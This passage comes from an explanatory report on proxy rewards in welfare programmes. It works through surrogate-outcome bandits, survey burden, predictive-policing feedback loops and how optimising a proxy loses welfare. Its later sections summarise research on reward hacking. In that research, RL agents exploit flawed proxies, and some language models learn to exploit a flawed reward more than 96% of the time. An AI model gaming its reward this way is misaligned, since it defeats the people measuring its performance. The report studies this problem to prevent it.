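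Mohammedalamen and Bowling call the problem hopeless if a programme never sees any rewards, because any policy could then be the best one. If nobody had ever surveyed the mothers, the phone programme would have the same problem in learning about health, however much listening data it had.

A less drastic approach is to predict unseen rewards from similar cases. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained a neural network on the rewards their robot could see. The robot did nearly as well as possible in some problems where no method can guarantee success, but in others the network extrapolated wrongly. To limit the harm from wrong predictions, they sample $N$ plausible reward models and improve the policy's average result under the $k$ worst of them. Setting $k = N$ ignores the risk, while a small $k$ is close to the worst-case rule. The method assumes that people without recorded outcomes resemble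 people with them, which is similar to the comparability assumption in the surrogate index.

### Choosing which outcomes to buy

Most programmes can measure some outcomes but not all of them. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, propose a method for choosing which, called the Audited Surrogate Bandit. Suppose that an employment office can afford $B$ interviews for $T$ jobseekers. For each person in turn, it goes through these steps:

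1. It observes her characteristics $X$ and assigns her to a course $A$.
2. It sees a free early measurement $M$, such as whether she has applied for jobs.
3. It decides whether to pay for an interview that reveals the outcome $Y$, scored between 0 and 1.
4. It updates its estimates of which rule for assigning courses is best.

By the time $M$ arrives, the office can no longer change her course, but it can still decide whether learning her outcome is worth an interview. The algorithm sets the probability of an interview roughly in proportion to the product of two quantities. The first is how much her outcome could help to choose between the rules still in contention. It cannot help if they would all have sent her to the same course. The second is how uncertain her outcome remains after $M$. If nearly everyone who has not applied for a job is unemployed, interviewing such a person adds little.

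#### Correcting the prediction

Interviewing some people more often than others would bias a simple average. The algorithm avoids this by starting from a prediction $h$ of the outcome, based on $X$, $A$ and $M$, and correcting it whenever it buys the real outcome:

$$\Phi = h + \frac{I}{p}\,(Y - h)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of an interview, and $I$ is 1 if the interview takes place and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the prediction is 0.6, the real outcome is 0.5, and $p$ is one quarter. Three times in four there is no interview and $\Phi$ is 0.6; otherwise $\Phi$ is $0.6 + 4 \times (0.5 - 0.6) = 0.2$. The average is 0.5, which matches the real outcome even though the prediction was wrong. A bad prediction makes $\Phi$ more variable but does not bias it, so the quantity being maximised is still the outcome, not the early measurement.

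This works only if $p$ is above zero for everyone whose outcome matters to the comparison. $p$ must also be the chance of obtaining the outcome, not just of asking for it, and the outcome must not affect that chance. Surveys often break this last condition, as mMitra's did when women missed interviews because they had lost a pregnancy. Giving extra weight to completed interviews cannot recover those missing outcomes.

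#### What a limited budget costs

Lee and Kosorok prove that with high probability, and apart from logarithmic factors, the regret compared with the best of $N$ candidate rules for $K$ actions is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{KT \log N}\,\left(1 + \sqrt{T/B}\right)$$

If $B$ is much smaller than $T$, dividing by $T$ limits the average loss per person to about $\sqrt{K \log N / B}$, which does not depend on the number of people served. Going from 500 interviews to 2,000 halves this limit whether the office serves 20,000 people or 200,000. With the same number of interviews, a larger programme therefore repeats its mistakes on more people without learning any faster. Lee and Kosorok also show that no method can avoid the factor $\sqrt{T/B}$ in the worst case, up to logarithms.

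A simple example shows the advantage of looking at the early measurement before deciding whether to measure the outcome. An office has two courses and doesn't know which is better. The same share $q$ of people apply for a job after either course. An applicant's outcome is 1 after the better course and 0 after the worse one, while everyone else's is one half after either course. Seeing that someone applied doesn't help the office tell which course is better, but it does show that measuring her outcome would settle the question.

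Let $T$ be 100,000 people, $B$ be 100 interviews, and $q$ be 1 in 200. If the office chooses whom to interview before it knows who applied, its 100 interviews reach half an applicant on average, so there is at least a 50% chance that they reach none. The office then has no evidence and picks the wrong course half the time, at a cost of 0.005 per person. Its expected regret is at least

$$100{,}000 \times 0.005 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 125$$

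in the less favourable of the two cases. In general the minimum is $T/(8B)$ when $q = 1/(2B)$. If the office waits to see who applied, it can interview the first applicant and know the answer. That takes about 200 people, and choosing at random for them costs about 0.5 in total, however large $T$ is. The example is extreme by design, since informative people are very rare and the early record identifies them perfectly.

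#### Simulations and video data

Lee and Kosorok's own simulations also support the idea. They used 8 actions, 256 candidate rules, 100,000 rounds and 3,000 measurements, with outcomes much noisier for 10% of cases than for the rest. The full method had clearly lower regret than versions based only on relevance or only on remaining uncertainty. It also did better than either measuring cases at random or measuring only the first 3,000 cases.

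They then used KuaiRec, a data set of people watching short videos. In each of 22,417 rounds, the algorithm picked one of five videos, always observed whether the person watched for more than 7 seconds, and could use some of its budget to measure the share of the video that she watched. They compared it with the version that uses only relevance. Using the early measurement helped most when the budget covered 4% to 8% of the outcomes. At 2% it hardly mattered, because the algorithm used 77% of its budget on an initial stretch in which it measured everything. At 24% both versions had plenty of data. At some budgets the algorithm made fewer mistakes along the way but ended with a policy no better than the other version's.

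mMitra's survey covered about 4.5% of the women in the study, so that range of budgets is realistic. But the early measurement here is part of the outcome itself, as it was in the Netflix tests. The researchers also had separate data, with outcomes, from which to learn how the two measures were related. An early measurement that predicts less well would save fewer interviews.

Like any contextual bandit, the method assumes that today's action does not change later situations, which may not be true for prompts like those in Oralytics. It also assumes that measuring an outcome does not affect later rounds and that the outcome is available as soon as the office pays for it.

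### When measuring is a burden

Gao and colleagues study the case where asking people questions makes them less willing to take part. Each day the agent decides whether to send a survey, which reveals the hidden state, and then whether to send an intervention. In the model, the survey affects the reward only through later states, for example by making someone less likely to open the app.

Let $b$ be the agent's belief about the hidden state $u$. Let $V_0$ be the best achievable value from here on if the agent has not sent a survey today, and $V_1$ the same value if it has. The advantage of sending one is

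$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b[V_0(u)] - V_0(b)}_{\text{better decision now}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b[V_1(u) - V_0(u)]}_{\text{effect on later days}}$$

The part for today's decision is never negative, because an agent that knows the state can still take the action it would have taken without knowing it. The part for later days is negative if surveys tire people.

Suppose a prompt is worth 4 if the person is receptive and −2 if she is not, and each survey reduces later engagement by an amount worth 0.6.

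| Chance that she is receptive | Best value without a survey | Value if the agent knew | Gain from knowing | Gain after the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The survey is worth sending only to the person the agent is unsure about, because the others' answers would probably not change what the agent does.

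HeartSteps is an app that encourages people to walk. Gao and colleagues tested their algorithm on 42 simulated users of the app, built from the data of 42 real participants. The hidden state was a person's commitment to being active, which was also the reward. When surveys were no burden, surveying every day worked best, and the algorithm that chose when to survey came close. When surveys were a burden, choosing when to survey did clearly better than the alternatives in two situations where commitment had a larger effect on whether a prompt would help. In most of the others, never surveying did best, partly because an algorithm that never surveys doesn't have to learn about the harm surveys do. The paper is inconsistent about which of its two levels of burden was lighter, but the formula suggests that choosing when to survey should do best under the lighter one.

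Surveys were less necessary because people's unprompted walking also gave information about their commitment, the hidden state. When the researchers removed that information, the algorithm that never surveyed did much worse. A programme can therefore reduce the burden of surveys by making better use of records it already has.

Being able to measure the state can also make learning much faster. In a general POMDP, the data needed may grow exponentially with the number of steps. Gao and colleagues prove that the option of measuring the state removes this exponential growth, but the proof covers only rewards that depend on the visible part of the state. It therefore doesn't cover the hard case for a welfare programme, where the benefit is hidden.

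The model also assumes that everyone answers truthfully. People who are tired of surveys may skip questions or tick boxes at random, which would make the measurement worse when the burden is greatest. The model counts this burden only when it reduces later rewards, so an hour of a sick person's time doesn't count if she remains engaged. Programme designers who care about that time should include it in the reward or limit the number of surveys.

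### When the allocation decides what is recorded

Some programmes cannot separate serving people from measuring them. A caseworker sees problems only in the homes she visits, and police discover many incidents only where they patrol. If software sends staff to the places with the most recorded problems, its past decisions shape the data it learns from.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this with an urn. The urn contains red balls for incidents recorded in district A and black balls for those in district B. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, sends the only patrol to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds an incident, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

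Suppose that both districts have the same true rate, but the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones. The next ball to be added will be red with probability 0.6, so the expected share of red balls afterwards is

$$0.6 \times \frac{7}{11} + 0.4 \times \frac{6}{11} = 0.6$$

The same is true at every later step. On average, more data therefore do not correct the 60:40 start, because A gets 60% of the patrols and so produces 60% of the new records. In any single city the share can drift, and it settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls. With 6 and 4 balls, the standard deviation of that value is about 15 percentage points. With 600 and 400, it is 1.5 points, so a city with a long biased history will almost certainly keep the bias.

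If the true rates differ at all, all patrols eventually go to the district with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%. They aim to divide patrols in proportion to crime, which would send about 52% to the second district, but the urn eventually sends 100% there. However, if the districts start level and no record ever expires, the split would typically reach 90:10 only after billions of recorded incidents. Larger differences in rates speed this up, and so does discarding old records, because each new record then counts for more.

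Ensign and colleagues' simulations used estimated rates of drug use in Oakland and let 1% of the balls disappear each day. Over 1,000 days, patrols converged on the busier of two districts, although it should have received only 56.7% of them. Adding incidents that residents report helped, because those do not depend on where patrols go. With equal weight on reported and discovered incidents, the paper's equation gives the busier district about 60% of patrols, which is much closer but still too high.

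Their correction is to discard discovered incidents in proportion to how often patrols visit the district. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the software drops 90% of the incidents that patrols discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. Suppose that each district has a true rate of 10%. In 100 days, patrols find nine incidents in A and one in B. The software keeps 0.9 of an incident from each on average, which correctly shows that the rates are equal. More generally, if $x$ is A's share of patrols and the true rates are $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, the expected additions are

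$$x\,\lambda_A\,(1-x) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x$$

and their ratio is $\lambda_A : \lambda_B$ whatever the value of $x$. Dividing each incident by the probability of a patrol would achieve the same thing without throwing data away, and is the same idea as dividing by $p$ in the Audited Surrogate Bandit. Ensign and colleagues chose to filter the records because a city can do this without access to the inside of its forecasting software. When they applied the filter to PredPol, a commercial system for directing patrols, its simulated forecasts moved around the correct split, though with a lot of noise.

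The correction assumes that patrols discover incidents, and residents report them, at the true rate in both districts. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, in which case the correction may fail. If two districts have equal crime but officers in A record the incidents they encounter at twice the rate of officers in B, the corrected urn will settle at 2:1. The correction also doesn't account for how much crime an extra patrol prevents, which matters more for welfare than how many incidents a patrol finds.

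A home-visiting service has the same problem if it ranks neighbourhoods by how many problems its visitors record. Dividing by the number of visits corrects for how often visitors went to each neighbourhood, but not for problems that families hide from them. A neighbourhood with no visits has no records to correct, so the service has to send someone there occasionally even when its forecasts show little need.

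## How a policy that maximises the proxy can lose welfare

Suppose a programme has complete records, knows exactly how each call changes listening, the proxy, and always picks the list of people to call that increases listening most. It can still lose welfare in four ways, each of which leaves a different sign in the data. Listening may be worth more to some people than to others, the proxy may leave out something that matters, harm may come after the period the planner considers, or the policy may create situations in which listening is no longer associated with better health.

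### Unequal welfare per unit of proxy

In the Whittle index example, persons A and B have engagement indices of 0.73 and 0.44. For a disengaged person in that example, the index is the number of discounted engaged weeks that one call adds. Suppose A already knows most of what the messages contain, so an engaged week gives her 0.2 units of health, while B has no other source of advice and gains 1.0 unit. Multiplying a person's rewards by a constant multiplies her index by the same constant.

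| | Engagement index | Health per engaged week | Welfare index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.73 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Person B | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0.44 |

The policy that maximises engagement calls A and gains a third as much health as calling B would. Listening benefits both women, so neither is harmed or has a reason to complain. Calling B would be better for health even if the women differed less, as long as an engaged week was worth less than 60% as much to A as to B.

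Predicting engagement more accurately does not fix this problem and can make it worse. If the software estimates A's chance of returning after a call at 0.25 when it is really 0.4, her engagement index falls to 0.36, so B gets the call and the health gain triples. When more data correct the estimate, the software goes back to calling A. The programme's reports then show an improvement, because each call adds 0.73 engaged weeks instead of 0.44.

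The warning sign is that each added week of listening yields less health towards the top of the list. Choosing between A and B at random would yield 0.50 units of health per added week, compared with 0.20 under the engagement policy. The subgroup check on past trials can reveal this decline if it covers several points in the ranking. Total listening and average health may both be rising even as the decline occurs.

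### A component of welfare that the proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a designer who cares about $L$ attributes of the world but can include only $J < L$ of them in the proxy. Utility $U(s)$ increases with every attribute of the state $s$. All the attributes draw on a limited resource, represented by the constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also increases with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$. The algorithm keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can.

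If this process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum, because as long as one is above its minimum, the algorithm can lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality. The table shows one possible path, which uses an invented starting point and assumes that no value can fall below zero.

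| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Spare resource used up | 3.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All four equal | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Later | 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| End | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because the system starts with unused resources and too little revenue and quality. After that, every gain in the proxy reduces utility more than it adds to it.

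Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually lowers utility below any given level $u$. First, for every $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must have a low enough minimum value. The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among the feasible states with utility of at least $u$. The algorithm can reach a higher score by lowering the omitted attribute further, so it must end up in states with utility below $u$.

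Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the set to be bounded. Define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resource:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

The set is bounded if $U$ and $C$ are each a sum of one term per attribute, each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, and raising an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource.

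The theorem depends heavily on how bad outcomes can get. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) restated it as saying roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists. The meta-review records a concern about how far the results apply to current real settings. For a call list, the worst outcome is fairly mild. SAHELI decides only who gets the week's calls, so apart from any harm that a call does, the worst it can do is waste them. The risk grows if managers also use listening figures to decide how health workers spend the rest of their time. Hours spent encouraging women to listen would then reduce the hours left for following up reports of bleeding.

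Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell respond to their own theorem by pointing out that people can update the objective. In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$, which starts at 1/6 for revenue and quality and 1/12 for the other two, so revenue and quality are the right attributes to reward. When all four reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop. More generally, the paper proves that rewarding the attributes with the highest sensitivity raises utility for a while, provided that the algorithm wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the proxy. If the algorithm may waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

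Another remedy is to have the algorithm hold every omitted attribute constant. The designer can then set the proxy so that any gain in it is an equal gain in utility. Using both remedies, with a new pair of rewarded attributes at each revision, leads to the best possible state. These remedies require someone to know how the omitted attributes are changing. A programme whose health outcomes take six months to arrive can't sensibly revise its reward every week, so its policy should change slowly too.

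The sign that a proxy omits a component of welfare is a decline in something that relies on the same staff, money or attention as the proxy. The programme can see the decline only if it records that thing, which health workers can often name before any data exist.

### Harm after the horizon

A proxy can also measure the right outcome but over too short a period. Suppose an employment office can place a jobseeker in a temporary job immediately, send her on a course, or leave her to search alone. Suppose also that people who take the temporary job stop looking for a better one, and that most of them are out of work a year later.

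| Action | Chance of work in year 1 | Chance of work in year 2 | Expected years in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate placement | 60% | 20% | 0.8 |
| No help | 40% | 50% | 0.9 |
| Course | 20% | 80% | 1.0 |

An office that counts only the first year will choose immediate placement. Over two years the options rank in the opposite order, and immediate placement leaves people worse off than no help.

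Adding the second year to the model may not be enough, because the discount factor can still give it too little weight. The three actions are equally good when work in year 2 counts two thirds as much as work in year 1. With weekly steps, a discount factor of 0.99 gives year 2 a relative weight of $0.99^{52}$, or 0.59, so the office would still place everyone immediately. A factor of 0.995 gives a weight of 0.77, and the office would choose the course.

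Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, classify this as an error of scope, where the proxy covers only part of the relevant time or space. In their spatial example, a city monitors speed only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Home visits could have a similar effect if the reward counted only the mother's health and the visits took time she would have spent with an older child.

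Harm after the horizon shows up as a difference between helped and unhelped people that shrinks or reverses as follow-up gets longer. In the example, immediate placement is 20 percentage points ahead of no help in year 1 and 30 points behind in year 2. A fading effect alone does not prove harm. In GAIN, the early employment gain faded, but the average gain over nine years was still clearly positive.

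### Situations in which the proxy no longer tracks welfare

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks welfare under the programme's present way of working. A policy that maximises the proxy may create situations that hardly ever arose before. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ describes this shift. It is the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends in each pair of state and action, and a policy's average reward is

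$$\sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

Suppose women who get calls several weeks in a row start leaving the messages playing in another room so that the calls will stop. They also lose trust in the programme's advice, so such a week is worth −1 for health.

| Kind of week | Listening | Health | Share under the old policy | Share under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not listening | 0 | 0 | 59.9% | 30% |
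| Listening to the message | 1 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Playing it to stop the calls | 1 | −1 | 0.1% | 30% |

The new policy raises average listening from 0.40 to 0.70 and lowers average health from 0.40 to 0.10. The correlation between listening and health falls from 0.99 under the old policy to 0.08 under the new one. An analyst who checked the proxy on records from the old policy would have found it almost perfect.

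*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) finds that in many realistic cases the proxy and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that a correlation measured under the old policy puts no limit on how bad a state can be if that policy never visited it.

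Before anyone measures an outcome, the programme can check for this problem by comparing how much time the old and new policies spend in each kind of situation and examining any that was rare and has become common. The comparison cannot show whether the proxy fails there, because a rare situation may also be a good one. Sometimes a simple rule prevents the problem. ARMMAN's sleeping states, which keep a woman off the list for a while after a call, would rule out this example.

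### When a proxy can never be hacked

With so many ways to fail, a designer might look for a proxy that cannot fail at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what this would take. Two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

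If no such pair exists, a change of policy that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward, and the proxy is unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes all policies that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so the expected return of a mixture of two policies is the weighted average of theirs. Suppose three calling policies rank in the same order by listening as they do by health.

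| Policy | Listening | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 5 | 4 |
| Best | 10 | 10 |
| Best with probability 0.45, otherwise worst | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The middle policy has more listening than the mixture but less health, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Some mixture will always produce a disagreement like this unless each policy's fraction of the distance from worst to best is the same on both scales. If it is, the two rewards rank all policies identically. This argument uses mixtures in which a coin toss at the start decides which policy to follow throughout. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result differently for policies that randomise afresh at each step. Considering only policies close to the best under the proxy does not avoid the problem.

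This standard is stricter than a programme needs. Suppose that an engaged week is worth 0.7 to A and 1.0 to B. Always calling A then gives the most listening and the most health, so the policy that maximises the proxy also maximises health. The proxy is still hackable by this standard, because calling A 70% of the time and nobody otherwise gives more listening than always calling B (0.51 against 0.44) but less health (0.36 against 0.44). Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking.

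If the planner chooses from a finite list of policies, unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward always exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, counting clean rooms is unhackable. If the last room is worth 3 instead, counting is hackable, because cleaning that room alone is worth more than cleaning the other two. A programme that compares four written calling rules could therefore have an unhackable proxy that is simpler than welfare. Software that adjusts calling probabilities continuously, as decision-focused learning does during training, searches a set of policies for which no such proxy exists.

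Laidlaw and colleagues use a more practical threshold, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising a reasonable proxy leaves the true reward below that of the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes this definition as less strict than Skalse's. Whether a policy counts as reward hacking then depends on the base policy. With the original values for A and B, calling A gains 0.15 units of health, so it counts as reward hacking if the base policy chooses between them at random (0.29 units), but not if the base policy makes no calls.

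### Stronger optimisers

Pan and colleagues ran early experiments on whether a more capable optimiser makes the loss worse. They built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They measured capability mainly by the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

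For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain network size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average journey time and the proxy was high average speed. Smaller networks let a self-driving car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the highway, but average journey time also rose because the people on the ramp were stuck there. An allocation rule that maximises an average can likewise abandon a few people for a small gain to everyone else.

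Longer training, finer control and more accurate observations also lowered the true reward in some tasks. In the Atari game, though, agents with larger networks flew better and did well on both the proxy and the true reward. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the two rewards were positively correlated even while the agent was exploiting the proxy.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied how common the pattern is. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The researchers generated thousands of small artificial MDPs with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, and increased the pressure to maximise the proxy step by step. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Pan and colleagues' rate is much higher, probably because they designed their proxies by hand to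 contain plausible mistakes. Neither rate is an estimate of how often welfare programmes go wrong. Even after falling from its peak, the true reward may still be well above the base policy's.

Karwowski and colleagues also explain geometrically why the true reward rises and then falls. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward defines a direction through it. At first the optimiser moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the proxy's direction and the true reward's are less than 90 degrees apart. Once the optimiser reaches a face, it can only move along that face, which may raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

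The capacity limit is such a face. Suppose the optimiser starts with no calls and raises A's and B's chances of a call in proportion to their engagement indices, 0.73 and 0.44, until the chances add up to one call. After that, it can raise engagement only by moving calls from B to A.

| Chance of calling A | Chance of calling B | Gain in engagement | Gain in health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
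| 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

If a pilot stopped at the third row, its results would show health and engagement rising together. Raising engagement by the last 0.11 loses two fifths of the health gain.

Karwowski and colleagues found a milder effect in short-sighted agents, but they used the same discount factor for the true reward and the proxy, so harm after the horizon didn't count as a loss. Their finding is therefore not a reason for a programme to plan less far ahead.

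Most later evidence comes from language models, where the proxy is often a model trained to predict human judgements. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between proxy and true reward grows predictably with optimisation. According to Karwowski and colleagues, the original study behind this finding also showed that the true reward declined less when the reward model was larger or had more training data. Better prediction helps there because the reward model is predicting the true reward itself, whereas a more accurate model of listening would still not measure welfare.

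One way to optimise a proxy is to draw several answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as the number of answers grows, the true reward can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the effect on the true reward depends on how the proxy's error is related to what the optimiser selects for.

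Size alone does not determine whether a language model learns to exploit a flawed proxy. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on such a proxy, and two of them, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended up exploiting it more than 96% of the time. A third, also with 8 billion parameters, hardly ever did, even after earlier training that made exploitation more likely.

None of these experiments allocates a scarce service to people, so they cannot show how large the welfare loss would be in a programme that does. They are still a good reason to check welfare again whenever a programme adopts a stronger method, even one that only predicts engagement better.

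### Misalignment, estimation error and chosen trade-offs

A policy can produce disappointing results even when the proxy is right. The estimates behind it may be bad, or it may achieve the programme's goal at some people's expense.

| | Proxy compared with the forecast | Welfare | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Lower | Lower than expected | Better data or a better model |
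| Misalignment | As forecast | Lower than another policy could achieve | A different reward or a limit on the policy |
| Chosen trade-off | As forecast | As intended in total, but some people get less | A different decision about who comes first |

Estimation error is almost certain when software picks the highest scores from a long list. Suppose a call would add exactly 0.30 weeks of listening for each of 639 women, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The 18 highest estimates will average about 0.41, but calling those women will add only 0.30 weeks each. Khalaf and colleagues compare this shortfall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The shortfall is visible in the listening records, whereas a loss caused by misalignment would not be.

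More data do not correct every estimation error. When patrols generate the records used to decide where patrols go next, the policy keeps repeating its mistake. Estimation error and misalignment can also occur together, and the first can hide the second, as it did when the call went to B because the estimate for A was wrong.

A trade-off, by contrast, involves no mistake about the facts. If an engaged week is worth the same to A and B, always calling A produces the most health in total, but B gets nothing. Herlihy and colleagues raise the question of whether this is just in relation to the Whittle index, and a better proxy or forecast cannot settle it.

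The same policy can count as misaligned or successful depending on whose welfare defines the true reward. Pan and colleagues count an insulin policy as a failure because it raises treatment costs for a patient with little money, although it lowers her medical risk. A patient who does not pay for her own insulin might well prefer it.

A programme can claim to have chosen a trade-off only if someone with the authority to make it did so openly, knowing who would lose. The reward $R(s)=s$ gives every engaged week the same value for every woman. The resulting list reflects a decision by the programme's managers and the women it serves if they have discussed and accepted that weighting. But if a designer used it because the database already contained listening times, nobody has yet decided that B should go without a call.

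## Correcting the reward and limiting the optimiser

If a programme's designers don't trust its proxy reward, they can limit how far the software optimises it, or they can change the reward. Setting a limit takes less knowledge of welfare, because the designers mainly have to measure how far the new policy has moved from the existing one. Changing the reward can lead the software to a better policy, but the designers have to know enough about welfare to choose a better reward.

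### A guarantee that depends on staying close

Average speed looked like a sensible proxy for short journeys because the two go together when ordinary people are driving. Laidlaw and colleagues build a definition on this idea. A proxy $\tilde R$ is $r$-correlated with the true reward $R$ if their correlation is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy $\pi_0$ visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r$$

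Here $J$ is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted, and the two $\sigma$s are the standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy.

The correlation gives a lower bound on the true reward of a new policy $\pi$:

$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

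The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the occupancy measure has shifted:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}$$

Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, and a policy raises the proxy by 0.5 standard deviations. At a divergence of 0.25, the deduction is $\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.25} = 0.3$, so the true reward must rise by at least $(0.5 - 0.3)/0.8 = 0.25$ standard deviations. If the same proxy gain comes with a divergence of 1, the deduction is 0.6 and the bound is −0.125, so the true reward may still have risen, but an increase is not guaranteed. For this proxy gain, the bound guarantees an increase only when the divergence is below about 0.69.

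Despite the factor $1/r$, the bound guarantees less for a weaker proxy, because no policy can raise the proxy by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. At a divergence of 0.25, the most that the bound can guarantee is 0.25 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.08 for a correlation of 0.3.

The earlier example of women who played messages in another room to stop the calls shows how a large divergence can be a warning sign. Listening and health had a correlation of 0.99 under the old policy, and the new policy raised listening by 0.61 standard deviations. But the share of weeks in which women only pretended to listen rose from 0.1% to 30%, which accounts for nearly all of the divergence of about 90. With these numbers, the bound allows health to fall by up to 0.61 standard deviations, and in the example it falls by almost exactly that much.

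The warning appears only if the records distinguish pretending from listening. If they show only that a message played for 30 seconds, the divergence seems to be 0.37, and the bound seems to guarantee a health gain of 0.54 standard deviations. The bound depends on the assumption that a given state and action always have the same true reward, which fails when the state leaves out something that the new policy changes.

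Nobody can observe the left side of the bound, so Laidlaw and colleagues maximise the right side. Without the constants, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \; J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The penalty shrinks as the correlation rises. In large simulations, a second neural network estimates the divergence by learning to tell the new policy's data from the base policy's. A programme with only a few states could estimate it from counts instead.

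They also prove that, for any correlation below 1, there are problems in which some policy would improve both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. In those problems, maximising the bound does not require the software to leave the base policy.

### Why similar actions are not enough

A common alternative is to penalise differences in actions in each state, as developers typically do when they train language models on human judgements. This penalty is easier to compute, but small differences in actions can add up to a very different life for the person affected.

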